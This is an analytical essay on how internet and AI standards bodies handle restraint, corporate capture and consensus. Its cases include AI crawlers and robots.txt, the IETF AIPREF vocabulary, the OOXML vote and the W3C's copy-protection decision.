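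AI crawlers obey robots.txt unevenly. In 2025 Taein Kim and colleagues at Duke University changed the instructions in their institution's file in controlled steps and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. Bots complied less as the instructions became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging AI crawlers, reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. Both sets of figures are rough because they can't fully capture crawlers that hide their identity, and TollBit profits when publishers are alarmed.

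Firms do sometimes seem to disguise their crawlers. In August 2025 the network company Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of switching to an undeclared crawler when websites blocked its declared one, which Perplexity disputed. Cloudflare said that in the same tests, OpenAI's crawler read the robots.txt file and stopped. Some firms evidently follow the rule even though they lose access to pages that other firms still collect.

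### The AI Preferences group

In January 2025 the IETF chartered the AI Preferences working group, or AIPREF, to produce a vocabulary of uses that a publisher can allow or refuse, and a way to attach those choices to content. Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan chair it. Its charter, reproduced in IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts*, puts technical enforcement and auditing of AI training out of scope, so any pressure to comply must come from elsewhere. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) points to one source, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose drafting helped to prompt the group's work. The code commits its signatories to follow machine-readable preferences, and most of the largest American and European developers have signed it.

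The group expected to finish in late summer 2025. It issued a last call in September, and several participants objected to the foundations of the drafts. The chairs' account, IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), highlights the objection that AI is a technique, not a purpose, so asking a developer not to use AI on a page is like asking it not to use the Python programming language. Search engines use AI at many stages, so a publisher who refused "AI" might also disappear from search results. The editors rewrote the vocabulary around purposes, such as producing a foundation model or showing search results, and the group moved its deadline to August 2026.

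Participants argued about three other matters as well.

- Uses after training. Today's AI products often fetch a page and feed it to a model to answer a user's question. Open Future (2026), a think tank where one of the vocabulary's editors works, described two positions on this in 2025 that proved "irreconcilable". The editors kept a broad category for it.
- A catch-all. Some participants wanted a category for all automated processing, so that a site owner need not foresee every future use. Others feared it would sweep in screen readers, captioning and other tools that disabled people rely on. digitalmedusa, in *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy*, made a similar complaint about broad opt-outs, which could block the summaries and translations that readers use.
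- Legal force. At a meeting in November 2025 one participant called it naive to think that companies could simply ignore the preferences, because the European Commission would probably treat an IETF standard as binding through the code of practice. Paul Keller, an editor of the vocabulary, replied that EU law did not make any of the work mandatory.

The account of these last two disputes comes from IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated summary, not the official minutes, so the attributions may be imperfect. According to the summary, the group reached no consensus on the catch-all and was "back to square one" after the failed last call. Writing from outside the group for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, Noble (2026) defended automated access in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, arguing that journalists and researchers depend on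 it.

The dispute about legal force shows that, for any restraint standard, the threat of penalties that would make firms comply also makes the text harder to write. Firms have little reason to fight over the breadth of a rule they can ignore, but they have reason to contest every word of one that carries penalties. Nottingham (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Standards and Policy*, wrote that a legal mandate imposed before a standard has proved itself turns a collaborative effort into a competitive one. California avoided this with Global Privacy Control by settling the policy in law and leaving engineers to design only the signal. AIPREF participants are trying to settle both together, under a European code whose force is uncertain.

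In the spring of 2026 the group lowered its aims. The minutes of its March session, published by the IETF (2026), have the chairs explaining that they had removed many of the contentious terms and were trying to finish a "Minimum Viable Product". The eighth revision of the vocabulary, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, appeared in September, after the new deadline had passed. It has three categories:

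- AI training: using content to change the learned parameters of a generative model.
- AI use: feeding content to a generative model when the user did not supply it directly.
- Search: selecting content and directing users to it, with links and short excerpts but no summaries.

Keller and Thomson warn that the text does not reflect the group's consensus. They write that whoever receives a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it. According to Cooper, participants had nearly settled the definitions of training and search by November but still disagreed over AI use.

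Four companies then moved ahead of the group. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would honour a single instruction in robots.txt refusing AI training. The same day, an Anthropic engineer submitted the specification to the IETF and told the group that his company had started building support for it. The specification, Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, is an individual draft that the group has not adopted. It uses the group's definition of training and lets a site owner write one entry addressed to AI training in general instead of listing every company's crawler. In *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, Rijo (2026) found that no company had yet said it was reading the instruction. Microsoft will start honouring it on 1 February 2027 and Google early that year, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave no date.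 The IETF group planned to meet in San Francisco in November, and on 6 November Nottingham was polling participants about another meeting in February 2027.

By acting together, the four companies removed part of the restraint problem, since none of them will lose training data to the other three by honouring a refusal. They can still lose it to developers who do not join. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* invites those developers to honour the instruction too, but describes the arrangement as voluntary. The restraint is also narrow. Cooper observes that the industry's attention has shifted from training to what models do with content afterwards, and that the instruction has no equivalent for search, although Google and Microsoft run nearly all search. She also thinks the instruction may become the de facto standard whatever the IETF decides. If it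 does, this will show that large firms can coordinate on a signal quickly, but nobody will know whether they restrain themselves until somebody checks what they train on.

### Refusing to write the standard

A standards body can also decline to help governments enforce their laws. In 1999, engineers working on internet telephony asked whether their protocols should let the police tap calls, as US law required of telephone companies. The early internet community had already made decisions on political matters such as privacy and military use, as ten Oever recounts, but this request was unusually direct. The IETF debated it in public and announced in RFC 2804, published in May 2000, that it would not consider requirements for wiretapping when writing standards. Its leaders argued that a global body was the wrong place to serve wiretapping laws because they differ from country to country. They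 also argued that the extra functions would make protocols more complicated and therefore less secure, and that someone would eventually abuse the access.

The IETF went further after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed in 2013 how much internet traffic governments were collecting. Nottingham writes in *Standards* that those revelations led the IETF to declare mass surveillance an attack on the internet. The IETF published the declaration as RFC 7258 in May 2014, asking designers to protect against such monitoring where they can.

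Neither decision needed a penalty, because the IETF was restricting its own work and controls what it publishes, so there was no outside firm to watch. But the IETF's refusal to work on wiretapping did not end the practice. Governments kept their laws, Cisco published its own design for interception equipment in 2004, and ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, wrote interception standards. Something similar happened when banks asked for a way to keep decrypting traffic inside their data centres under TLS 1.3. The working group did not agree to it, but in 2018 ETSI published a variant that allowed it.

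Refusals held best when the firms that would have to implement a proposal also refused. The IETF debated whether HTTP/2, a new version of the web's main protocol, should require encryption, and decided not to require it. But the main browser makers supported HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections, so website owners who wanted to use it had to encrypt. *The Power of 'No' in Internet Standards* (Nottingham, 2026) concludes that a company shows its power most plainly when it declines to implement something, especially if it controls a product, such as a browser, that others have to work with.

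A standards body could refuse to write specifications for stripping safeguards from a model, or deny its label to any model released without outside testing. Such refusals take little effort to maintain, but they matter only to developers who want something from the body, and a developer who publishes weights may want nothing. Withholding a common design for wiretapping had some effect because tapping calls across many companies' networks is much easier with one. Publishing a model, by contrast, takes a file and a place to put it, and people can run it with existing software. Later refusals don't affect people who already have copies.

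A company that hosts models or rents out computing power could penalize a developer by withholding something the developer needs. A developer can also refuse on its own to release a dangerous model. That puts it in Firm A's position in the table when Firm A delays and Firm B ships, where Firm A gets 4 and Firm B gets 10.

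## Who takes part, and how large firms gain control

A firm has good reason to send people to the meetings where a rule is drafted if that rule could cost it money. Some of those people will improve the text, and others will weaken it until it costs their employer nothing. A standards body is captured when the parties it should constrain control it and its rules come to serve them.

Proving capture requires showing that a text or decision went the firms' way because of the position they held. A long list of company employees does not show this, since firms with many participants can still disagree with each other. The record contains many attendance figures but much less proof of this kind.

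### The cost of staying in the room

Someone who wants to influence an internet standard has to follow it for years. Huitema, in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, found that the average document took three years and four months from first draft to publication, with most of that time spent in the working group. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021), which analysed 2.4 million IETF emails, found that the wait has grown. A large company can pay somebody to attend throughout, but a small charity usually can't.

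Work on AI standards is similarly demanding. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, one of whom estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. An expert from a non-profit complained of waiting nine months just for access to documents, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

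Money is only one barrier to taking part. For *Changing Minds and Machines* (2021), Cath-Speth spent three years observing human rights advocates at the IETF and conducted 65 interviews. The thesis describes working practices that exclude outsiders, and a habit of treating human rights as politics and therefore somebody else's concern. Cath-Speth calls this "engineered innocence", and argues that engineers mostly took up public interest questions when these touched their own political commitments, such as liberty and autonomy. Cath-Speth belonged to a network of public interest technologists and sympathised with the advocates. Still, the study helps explain why a body that is open to anyone can keep much the same participants. It does not show that companies created this culture, though they benefit if their critics give up.

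### Individuals who have employers

The IETF treats every participant as an individual, but many work for firms with an interest in the outcome. Judging by email addresses, about half of participants came from the private sector in 1993, and more than 80% did by 2001. These figures don't capture all company funding. At a 2021 workshop on IETF data held by the IAB, the IETF's senior architecture board, participants discussed the need to trace "indirect" affiliations, such as funding from a company that does not employ the person.

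The W3C records affiliations more fully because its members are organisations. Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025), in *Who shapes Web standards?*, counted the people in 195 W3C groups in July 2024. Some of these groups, including all those that write standards, are open only to members, staff and invited experts. In those groups, 20 of 397 organisations supplied half of the representatives. Google had 693 people across all the groups, three times as many as Microsoft, which came second. Large companies supplied 69% of all members' representatives.

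These numbers measure presence, not voting power, because each W3C member has one vote however many people it sends. A large team can still argue its position in more meetings at once and make it look widely shared. Xavier and colleagues also found that small organisations have room to lead, because the W3C's work is divided into separate projects and most members concentrate on one subject. The large companies focus on work related to browsers and advertising, so a smaller member has its best chance on subjects that matter less to them. Release norms are unlikely to be such a subject, because they matter a great deal to the companies that build frontier models.

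### What commercial participation did to the IETF

The best measurement of how commercial interests change a standards body comes from Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*. It begins with a model of a committee in which each member sponsors a proposal and everyone must agree on one. The winner can offer concessions to the *k* other members. If the chosen proposal has quality *q* and the winner gives each of the others a concession of *b*, the payoffs are:

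- winner: π(*q*, 1) − *kb*
- each other member: π(*q*, 0) + *γb*

Here π is the value of having the standard, which is higher for the member whose own proposal won. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the winner's loss from a concession that the recipient gains. If γ is 0.6, a concession that lowers the winner's payoff by 10 raises the recipient's by only 6.

A losing member accepts a deal only if it is worth at least as much to them as continuing to argue. Some delay is useful, because proposals improve over time. But the committee argues for too long when winning brings a private benefit and concessions are worth less to the losers than to the winner who makes them. The winner would then have to give up too much to get their agreement, so the losers hold out in the hope that their own proposal will win later.

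To test this, Simcoe collected 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups had considered between 1993 and 2003. He measured commercial interest by the share of organisations on each group's mailing list with ".com" or ".net" addresses, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Commercial groups might be slow for other reasons, such as harder technical problems, so he compared standards with the IETF's informational and experimental documents. These go through the same process but carry no endorsement, so firms have little reason to fight over them. If commercial participation slowed standards more than it slowed these documents, conflict over the standard was the likely cause.

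In the 2010 manuscript of the study, each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. That participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies roughly eight more months for a typical standard. Drafts by academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer than others, perhaps because those authors were less able or willing to offer concessions.

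An email address is a crude sign of commercial interest, and the comparison fails if engineers also fought over informational documents. The result also doesn't show who won. If anything, long delays suggest that no single firm controlled the groups, since firms were holding up each other's proposals. The delays do show that an open process slows down as the money at stake grows, which favours participants who can wait.

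### Writing the first draft

The editor of a standard drafts the text that other participants then have to argue against. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that a Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its use of AI. The same employee then became editor of the related work on JTC 21, the committee that CEN and CENELEC set up to write standards supporting the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission has approved one of these standards, companies that follow it can presume that they comply with the corresponding part of the Act.

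According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American companies pushed for the Europeans to adopt 42001 unchanged. Opponents pointed out that it covers how an organisation runs itself, while the Act covers products. The dispute delayed work on quality management for more than a year, until the committee agreed to review 42001 line by line and depart from it where necessary.

Its definition of risk was also a problem. ISO usually defines risk in terms of an organisation's objectives, so a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profits. The Commission confirmed that this did not match the Act. The same expert recalled that nobody had challenged the definition at ISO and IEC until it came up in the European committee, where it would have had legal consequences.

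This is stronger evidence than a headcount because it concerns what a text would have allowed. It also shows a partial remedy, since the fault was found by a second body that had different members and could check the text against a law. The account relies heavily on an anonymous participant, but the Commission's confirmation supports the central point.

Firms also gain influence when their employees hold leadership posts. A vice president of Huawei's research arm chairs SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, and company employees run many of its working groups. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations to JTC 21. The head of a delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed, and so is not free to vote as their employer would like. One participant thought that the role's influence lay in smaller things, such as asking for clarification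 at the right moment.

### Browser makers take over HTML

Firms that decline to implement a standard, as browser makers did with unencrypted HTTP/2, can also write their own, as happened with HTML. In 2004 the W3C was working on XHTML 2, a stricter successor to HTML that would not have been compatible with existing pages. At a workshop that June, Mozilla and Opera asked the W3C to extend HTML instead, so that pages could work more like applications. Participants voted against the idea 14 to 8. Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera set up their own group, the WHATWG, and began extending HTML themselves.

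The W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, conceded in 2006 that the attempt to move the web to the stricter format all at once had not worked. The W3C started a new HTML group the next year, took the WHATWG's text as its starting point, and later abandoned XHTML 2. The two organisations then published competing versions for several years. In 2019 the W3C agreed to stop and left the WHATWG in charge of the standard. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla make up the WHATWG's steering group. Anyone can propose a change, but a new feature normally needs support from at least two browser makers.

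The browser makers had a good case. They knew what existing pages needed, and HTML improved under their management. Website builders and users also had little use for a standard that no browser supported. But the W3C could not stop its strongest members from leaving, and the WHATWG did not need its permission because it wrote its own text. Anyone can write a rival standard, but that freedom is most useful to firms that can also implement it.

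Firms can also shift standards work to international bodies without leaving the European ones. CEN takes about a third of its standards directly from ISO, and CENELEC takes about four-fifths of its standards from IEC, so a company that prefers a less strict text can press for the international version. The EU pays consumer, environmental, labour and small-business groups to take part in European committees, but these groups have no automatic seat at ISO or IEC and would need twice the resources to follow both levels.

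### Packing the vote on Microsoft's document format

In December 2006 the industry body Ecma approved OOXML, Microsoft's format for Office documents, and submitted the roughly 6,000-page text to ISO and IEC under a fast-track procedure. ISO had already approved OpenDocument, a rival format supported by IBM and Sun. To pass, OOXML needed votes from two-thirds of the committee's participating countries, and no more than a quarter of all the countries voting could oppose it.

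The number of participating countries rose from 30 to 41 before the vote, and most of the newcomers that took a side supported OOXML. In Sweden, more than twenty companies joined the national committee shortly before its vote, most of them Microsoft's business partners, and the committee voted yes by a wide margin. It then emerged that a Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support in connection with joining, which the company called a mistake. The Swedish standards institute annulled the result because one participant had voted more than once, but the rules allowed companies to join at the last minute and vote as a business partner wished. Sweden abstained.

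In September 2007 OOXML failed both tests, with 53% of participating countries in favour and 26% of all votes against. Delegates then had five days in Geneva to deal with about a thousand proposed responses to national comments, and settled most of them without discussion. By the end of March 2008 enough countries had changed their votes for the standard to pass, with 75% in favour and 14% against.

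Packing therefore did not decide the first vote. Nobody can say how much it contributed to the second, since the text had changed and both sides had lobbied hard, with IBM campaigning against OOXML in many countries. Packing more clearly damaged the committee itself. Many of the new members stopped returning ballots after the contest, and for a time the committee could not approve unrelated work because too few members voted.

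### Who sits on the European AI committee

Nobody outside JTC 21 has a full list of its members, because CEN and CENELEC don't publish one and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else attends or whom they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they took part or whom others named as participants. It then compared them with the membership lists that some national committees publish. National committees, rather than individual experts, hold the votes.

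| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16% | 9% |
| France | Not given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people | Not given | Not given |

The Commission put the number of JTC 21 experts at more than 200, so the count misses at least a quarter of them. It may also overrepresent some groups, such as consultants, who have more reason than most people to advertise such work on LinkedIn. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias, but it could not confirm every claim, and it had set out to criticise the committee. The published national lists are more reliable and show a similar majority.

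The figures also don't show some of the coordination. A company with offices in several countries can join several national committees and hire consultants in others. One experienced participant described people from seven countries raising their hands to make similar points, and recalled later learning that "they all have the same line manager". Speakers are identified in meetings only by name and country, so others may mistake one company's view for a consensus.

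The European Commission (2025) answered that its officials were following this work far more closely than usual. It accepted that industry was in the majority but thought this natural for technical texts. It also said that civil society had more experts on the committee than in other areas of product safety. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. In reply to the inquiry, the Commission said that the department concerned held no documents showing whom the experts worked for. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the case ended on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration. The make-up of the committee has not changed.

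### When frontier developers stay away

Large firms dominate these committees, but frontier AI companies are not always among them. Several interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that some advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the formal bodies. They suggested that telecommunications companies have to follow standards work because their equipment must connect with everyone else's, while a language model works without an ISO standard. The absent AI companies put their effort into industry groups that move faster and produce documents that serve much the same purpose.

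For a case study of fairness in large language models, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people, chosen to include those who write standards, those in competing organisations, and those who use standards in companies and governments. Interviewees respected the international bodies' procedures and reputation but saw four obstacles: too few companies adopt the standards, wealthy participants have too much influence, committees struggle with questions of value, and a standard takes 18 to 36 months to produce. On questions of value, one interviewee pointed out that a standard following an American rule of thumb for fair hiring would be illegal to use in Britain.

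From this, Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should write general standards for well-understood problems and leave detailed, fast-moving tests to more agile organisations, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes. They stress that one case cannot represent all AI standards. The case still applies to release norms in the most important respects, because a release norm would also cover new technology and impose costs that developers can avoid by not taking part.

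The more agile organisations have their own problems of control. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compares the IETF with the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies set up in December 2025. The foundation looks after several projects. The main one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created a year earlier as a common way for AI agents to connect to outside tools.

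Eight companies hold the foundation's top tier of membership, the most its charter allows. Each appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. The next tier shares a single seat on the board, and the lower tiers have none. For the first three years, the companies that contributed the founding projects (Anthropic, Block and OpenAI) can veto changes to the charter. MCP has two lead maintainers, who serve for life and have ultimate authority over its direction.

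At the IETF, ten people drawn at random from regular participants choose most of the leaders, and twenty eligible participants can start proceedings to remove one. Bucknall and colleagues also mention complaints that companies control the IETF through the people they employ, and an analysis in which the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019. Unlike the foundation, though, the IETF gives participants a way to remove a leader.

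They don't accuse anyone of abusing these powers, and acknowledge that concentrated authority might even help make MCP secure. But a dispute in April 2026 shows why the question matters. Security researchers warned that an attacker who could alter a program's MCP settings might run any command on the user's computer. Anthropic replied that the protocol assumes those settings are trustworthy, so whoever built the program was responsible for protecting them. Anthropic had a reasonable argument, since one proposed fix would have disabled existing tools until their authors updated them. But it was also deciding who should bear a risk, and those people had no vote.

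### The case for letting large firms in

A committee without the firms that build the technology might write a fair standard that cannot work. Engineers who run large networks or train frontier models know which tests are practical and which safeguards users can easily get around. ISO's networking protocols lost to the IETF's partly because delegates negotiated a full design before anyone had built it, and XHTML 2 failed for a similar reason.

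Large firms can also check each other. IBM's opposition was one reason OOXML received so much scrutiny. Apple and Mozilla objected when Google proposed Topics, a system for showing adverts based on the subjects a person had browsed. In early 2023 the W3C's technical reviewers asked Google not to go ahead. Google added Topics to Chrome later that year anyway, then announced in 2025 that it would retire it. Google's rivals could stop Topics from becoming an agreed standard, but not from being added to Chrome.

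This check depends on the firms wanting different things. Apple earns far less from advertising than Google, so it loses little by defending privacy. Firms that would all save money under a weaker rule have no reason to expose each other. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, says many of its participants prefer standards that describe good practice to ones that a regulator could enforce.

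### Testing the remedies

The most common remedy is to require a balance of interests, and US policy expects such a balance in the private bodies whose standards federal agencies use. But a balanced membership list shows little about who does the work. An official on one national AI committee said that about twenty people kept up with the drafts and at most five wrote them. The same pattern appears among countries at SC 42, which has 45 participating members. Roberts and Ziosi heard that members from poorer countries often abstain because they have not been able to follow the discussions.

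Funding public-interest participants addresses that problem directly. The EU funds four organisations to represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in its standards bodies. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had improved protections for fundamental rights in the working groups. The smaller number of outsiders at ISO and IEC may help explain why the definition of risk went unchallenged there. But the four organisations have no vote, and their funding is often inadequate. One of them, the European Trade Union Confederation, said that gathering members' comments while attending meetings was a full-time job.

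Wider participation can also slow a committee down. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that newcomers who could not attend regularly would reopen questions the group had nearly agreed on. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from poorer countries, so that the same people can stay. Funding people for only a few months would mostly add to the delays.

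Limits per employer have the clearest logic but are easy to get around. The IETF allows no more than two people with the same main affiliation on its ten-person nominating committee. This stops one company from choosing the leaders, but not from employing several of them. Sweden's rule of one vote per participant covered the double vote on OOXML but not the votes of business partners. On JTC 21, confidentiality makes a limit almost impossible to check. Any such rule would require participants, including consultants, to disclose their employers and clients.

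A different approach is to give some decisions to someone with no stake in the outcome. Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* models a committee whose members hold out for their own proposals. In the model, a neutral outsider who breaks deadlocks can produce better results than letting members wear each other down or choosing at random, even if the outsider doesn't know which proposal is best. This result is theoretical, and a real committee would first have to agree on who counts as neutral.

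### Why a handful of developers is harder

Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, whereas thousands of organisations implement internet protocols, so a limit on committee seats per employer would be more effective for AI standards. If a thirty-seat committee allowed two people per employer, five developers could fill at most ten seats directly, leaving twenty for security experts, customers, academics and the public. In an industry with hundreds of firms, fifteen of them could fill the whole committee under the same limit.

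Frontier developers can weaken a release norm after the vote by refusing to follow it. When one of a thousand similar firms rejects a standard, the rest still follow it, but when one of five frontier developers rejects a release norm, its model may give people the abilities that the others held back. That weakens the other four's reason to comply, as the newcomer did in the earlier example of a joint delay. Each developer can therefore bargain by threatening to walk away, which almost no single website or network operator could do. The committee can outvote all five developers, but it may then have a rule that none of them follows.

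Knowledge is also concentrated among the developers. Anyone with enough skill can write software from an IETF draft and report where the draft fails, but outsiders cannot build a frontier model to check whether a proposed safety test works, and they depend on the developers for access to existing models. Many of the people who understand these systems best work for the developers, have worked for them, or hope to, so it is hard to find a chair who is both expert and independent.

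The handful of large developers would also all save money if a capability threshold were higher or a waiting period shorter, whereas browser makers often have no such shared interest. They disagree mainly about open-weight models, because a company that sells access gains if a rule makes it harder for rivals to give weights away. A committee of large developers could therefore write a rule that is lenient about their own releases and strict about other people's, and present it as caution. Outside participants would need to know enough about the models to tell whether a restriction is necessary or just serves the developers.

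## How agreement is declared and dissent is handled

Even a well-chosen committee will have members who disagree with the finished text. At the IETF, the chair of each working group judges whether the group has agreed. ISO and IEC count national votes, while the W3C asks its members to review a standard and then rules on their objections. The three methods differ most in how they treat dissenters.

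### Rough consensus

Bradner (1998), in *Working Group Guidelines*, set the rules for IETF working groups. Under these rules the dominant view prevails, but 51% of a group is too few for rough consensus and 99% is more than enough. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, complained that chairs had drifted into counting supporters, and described how they should work instead:

1. The chair asks who cannot live with a proposal, and why. Asking whether everyone likes it only collects complaints from people who would have preferred something else.
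2. The group considers each objection. It can change the text, persuade the objector, or explain why fixing the problem would cost more than it is worth.
3. If the objector is still unhappy, the chair judges whether the group understood the problem and gave a reasoned answer. If it did, the chair can declare rough consensus anyway.
4. The chair issues a working group last call, a final chance to raise problems with the whole text, before sending it to the steering group.

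Suppose an objector wants protocol Y because it is simpler than protocol X. The others agree, but reply that they already have software much like X and don't want to risk an untested design. That answers the objection, whether or not the objector accepts it. A hundred people writing "the objection isn't valid" without giving a reason would not answer it.

A majority is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for rough consensus. If a hundred people support a protocol and five point out that it will congest the network, the group has no consensus until someone deals with the congestion. In Resnick's opposite case, about five active experts answer a colleague's objection, and the colleague then recruits a hundred people from his company to repeat it. The chair asks each of them for new information and, if they have none, can declare rough consensus despite their objections. Microsoft's partners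 could swing Sweden's committee on OOXML by turning up, but this method gives newcomers no votes. The IETF has no membership list, so it could not determine who was entitled to vote anyway.

At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal. The chair can then judge roughly where the room stands and which objections to discuss first. Humming produces no count that could be mistaken for a result. Resnick wanted chairs to treat a hum as the start of a discussion, but some were treating it as an anonymous vote.

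He also ruled out two kinds of false agreement. People sometimes stop arguing because they are tired, which leaves their objections unanswered. Others agree to drop their objections to each other's proposals, so both faults stay in the finished text.

All this depends on a chair with enough technical knowledge to tell a good answer from a poor one and enough independence to tell a majority that it has not answered an objection. The IETF has never fully settled which test the chair should apply. In *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013), a reader objected that Resnick's draft was presented as a clarification of IETF practice but changed it. Resnick conceded that his view departed from the older wording, and his document is advisory. As of March 2026, *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures*, by Salz, Schinazi and Bradner, was still a draft replacement for the 1998 rules.

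Anyone who thinks a chair got it wrong can appeal. Under the IETF's standards process, RFC 2026, the objector first goes back to the chair, then to an area director, a member of the steering group who oversees working groups in one field. The appeal can then go to the whole steering group, the IESG, and after that to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). The IAB's decision on whether people followed the procedures is final. Only a claim that the procedures themselves are unfair can go further, to the trustees of the Internet Society, the non-profit organisation behind the IETF. Until that last stage, everyone who hears the appeal is an IETF insider. Objectors have two months to appeal a decision, and each body chooses how to handle the case.

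### Counting countries at ISO

ISO and IEC also define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition on important points, and their committees seek it while drafting. But the final decision is a ballot in which, as with OOXML, at least two-thirds of participating members must vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against. Abstentions don't count. In both ballots below, 30 participating members and 14 other countries vote.

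| | Participating members | Other countries | Share of all votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot 1 | 21 for, 9 against (70% in favour) | 13 for, 1 against | 10 of 44, or 22.7% | Passes |
| Ballot 2 | 21 for, 9 against (70% in favour) | 10 for, 4 against | 13 of 44, or 29.5% | Fails the second test |

A country's no vote counts only if the country gives technical reasons for it. If three of the four other countries that opposed the text in the second ballot gave no such reasons, 10 of 41 votes, or 24.4%, would be against, and the standard would pass.

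Anyone can check ISO's vote count, unlike a chair's judgement. But a country may vote yes without having read the text, and the count treats a well-founded objection the same as a weak one that comes with reasons. ISO also allows appeals. Four countries appealed after OOXML passed, but the ISO and IEC management boards found too little support to take the appeals further.

### The W3C and copy protection

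At the W3C, someone who disagrees with a decision can register a formal objection. The rules encourage objectors to propose a change that would satisfy them. Tim Berners-Lee, as director, ruled on these objections until 2023. A Council made up of the chief executive and the members of two mostly elected boards now rules on them. The Council seeks agreement and votes if it cannot reach it. In some cases, 5% of W3C members can then force a vote of the whole membership.

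Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), the copy-protection standard, put the older system under the most strain. Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed it in 2012. It connects a web page to a decryption module, proprietary software that unlocks the video. The W3C standardised the connection and left the module to the companies that make it.

Opponents objected that browsers would contain code users could not inspect, that small browser makers would depend on a licence from a module's owner, and that people who adapt video for disabled viewers might have to break the protection to do so. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) concentrated on Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which makes it illegal to get around copy protection, even for many purposes that do not infringe copyright. A researcher who found a security flaw in a decryption module could therefore face a lawsuit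 for revealing it.

EFF did not expect to keep copy protection off the web, so it proposed a covenant. W3C members would promise not to use laws against bypassing copy protection to pursue people who bypassed it for a lawful purpose, such as security research or making video accessible. Members could still sue for copyright infringement. EFF modelled the covenant on the W3C's patent policy, under which companies that help write a standard agree to license the patents it needs without charge. Members could not agree on the covenant, and the W3C declined to make it a condition of publishing the copy protection standard. The W3C instead offered voluntary guidance on how companies should treat researchers who report flaws.

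Berners-Lee defended EME in February 2017, before the members' formal review. He argued that studios would insist on copy protection whatever the W3C did, and that users would have more security and privacy in a browser than in each company's own application. The argument was reasonable, but he had publicly taken a side before ruling on the objections. He overruled them in July. EFF gathered enough support to force a vote. In September, 108 members backed the decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. The W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day.

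Leaving out abstentions, 65.5% of the W3C members who voted supported EME. That would have failed ISO's approval rules, because it was two votes short of the 110 needed for a two-thirds majority and the 34.5% against was well over the limit of a quarter. The comparison is rough, since ISO counts countries and the W3C counts organisations. Still, the W3C says it works by consensus, and it published EME over the opposition of about a third of the members who took a side.

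### The post-quantum appeals at the IETF

The IETF dispute concerned how two computers agree on a secret key at the start of a TLS connection. Most connections have used elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break. The US standards agency NIST chose a replacement, ML-KEM, and published it in 2024. A connection can use ML-KEM alone or combine it with elliptic curves in a hybrid, which stays secure as long as either part does.

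The working group adopted a hybrid draft in March 2025 without a dispute. On 1 April its chairs asked whether to also adopt a draft by Deirdre Connolly that covered ML-KEM alone. Of the 30 people who answered, 23 were in favour, 6 were against and one was ambivalent. The chairs declared consensus on 15 April. Connolly, who was also a chair, recused herself from the decision.

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein appealed in *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), pointing to SIKE, a post-quantum method used on tens of millions of real connections in a 2019 experiment. Researchers broke SIKE in 2022, and only the elliptic curves used alongside it kept the users' data safe. He argued that dropping the elliptic curves contradicted the group's goal of improving security. Among other participants, Stephen Farrell had seen no principle that would let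 the group accept this draft and refuse other countries' preferred algorithms, and Andrey Jivsov had thought that a third option would make software more complicated.

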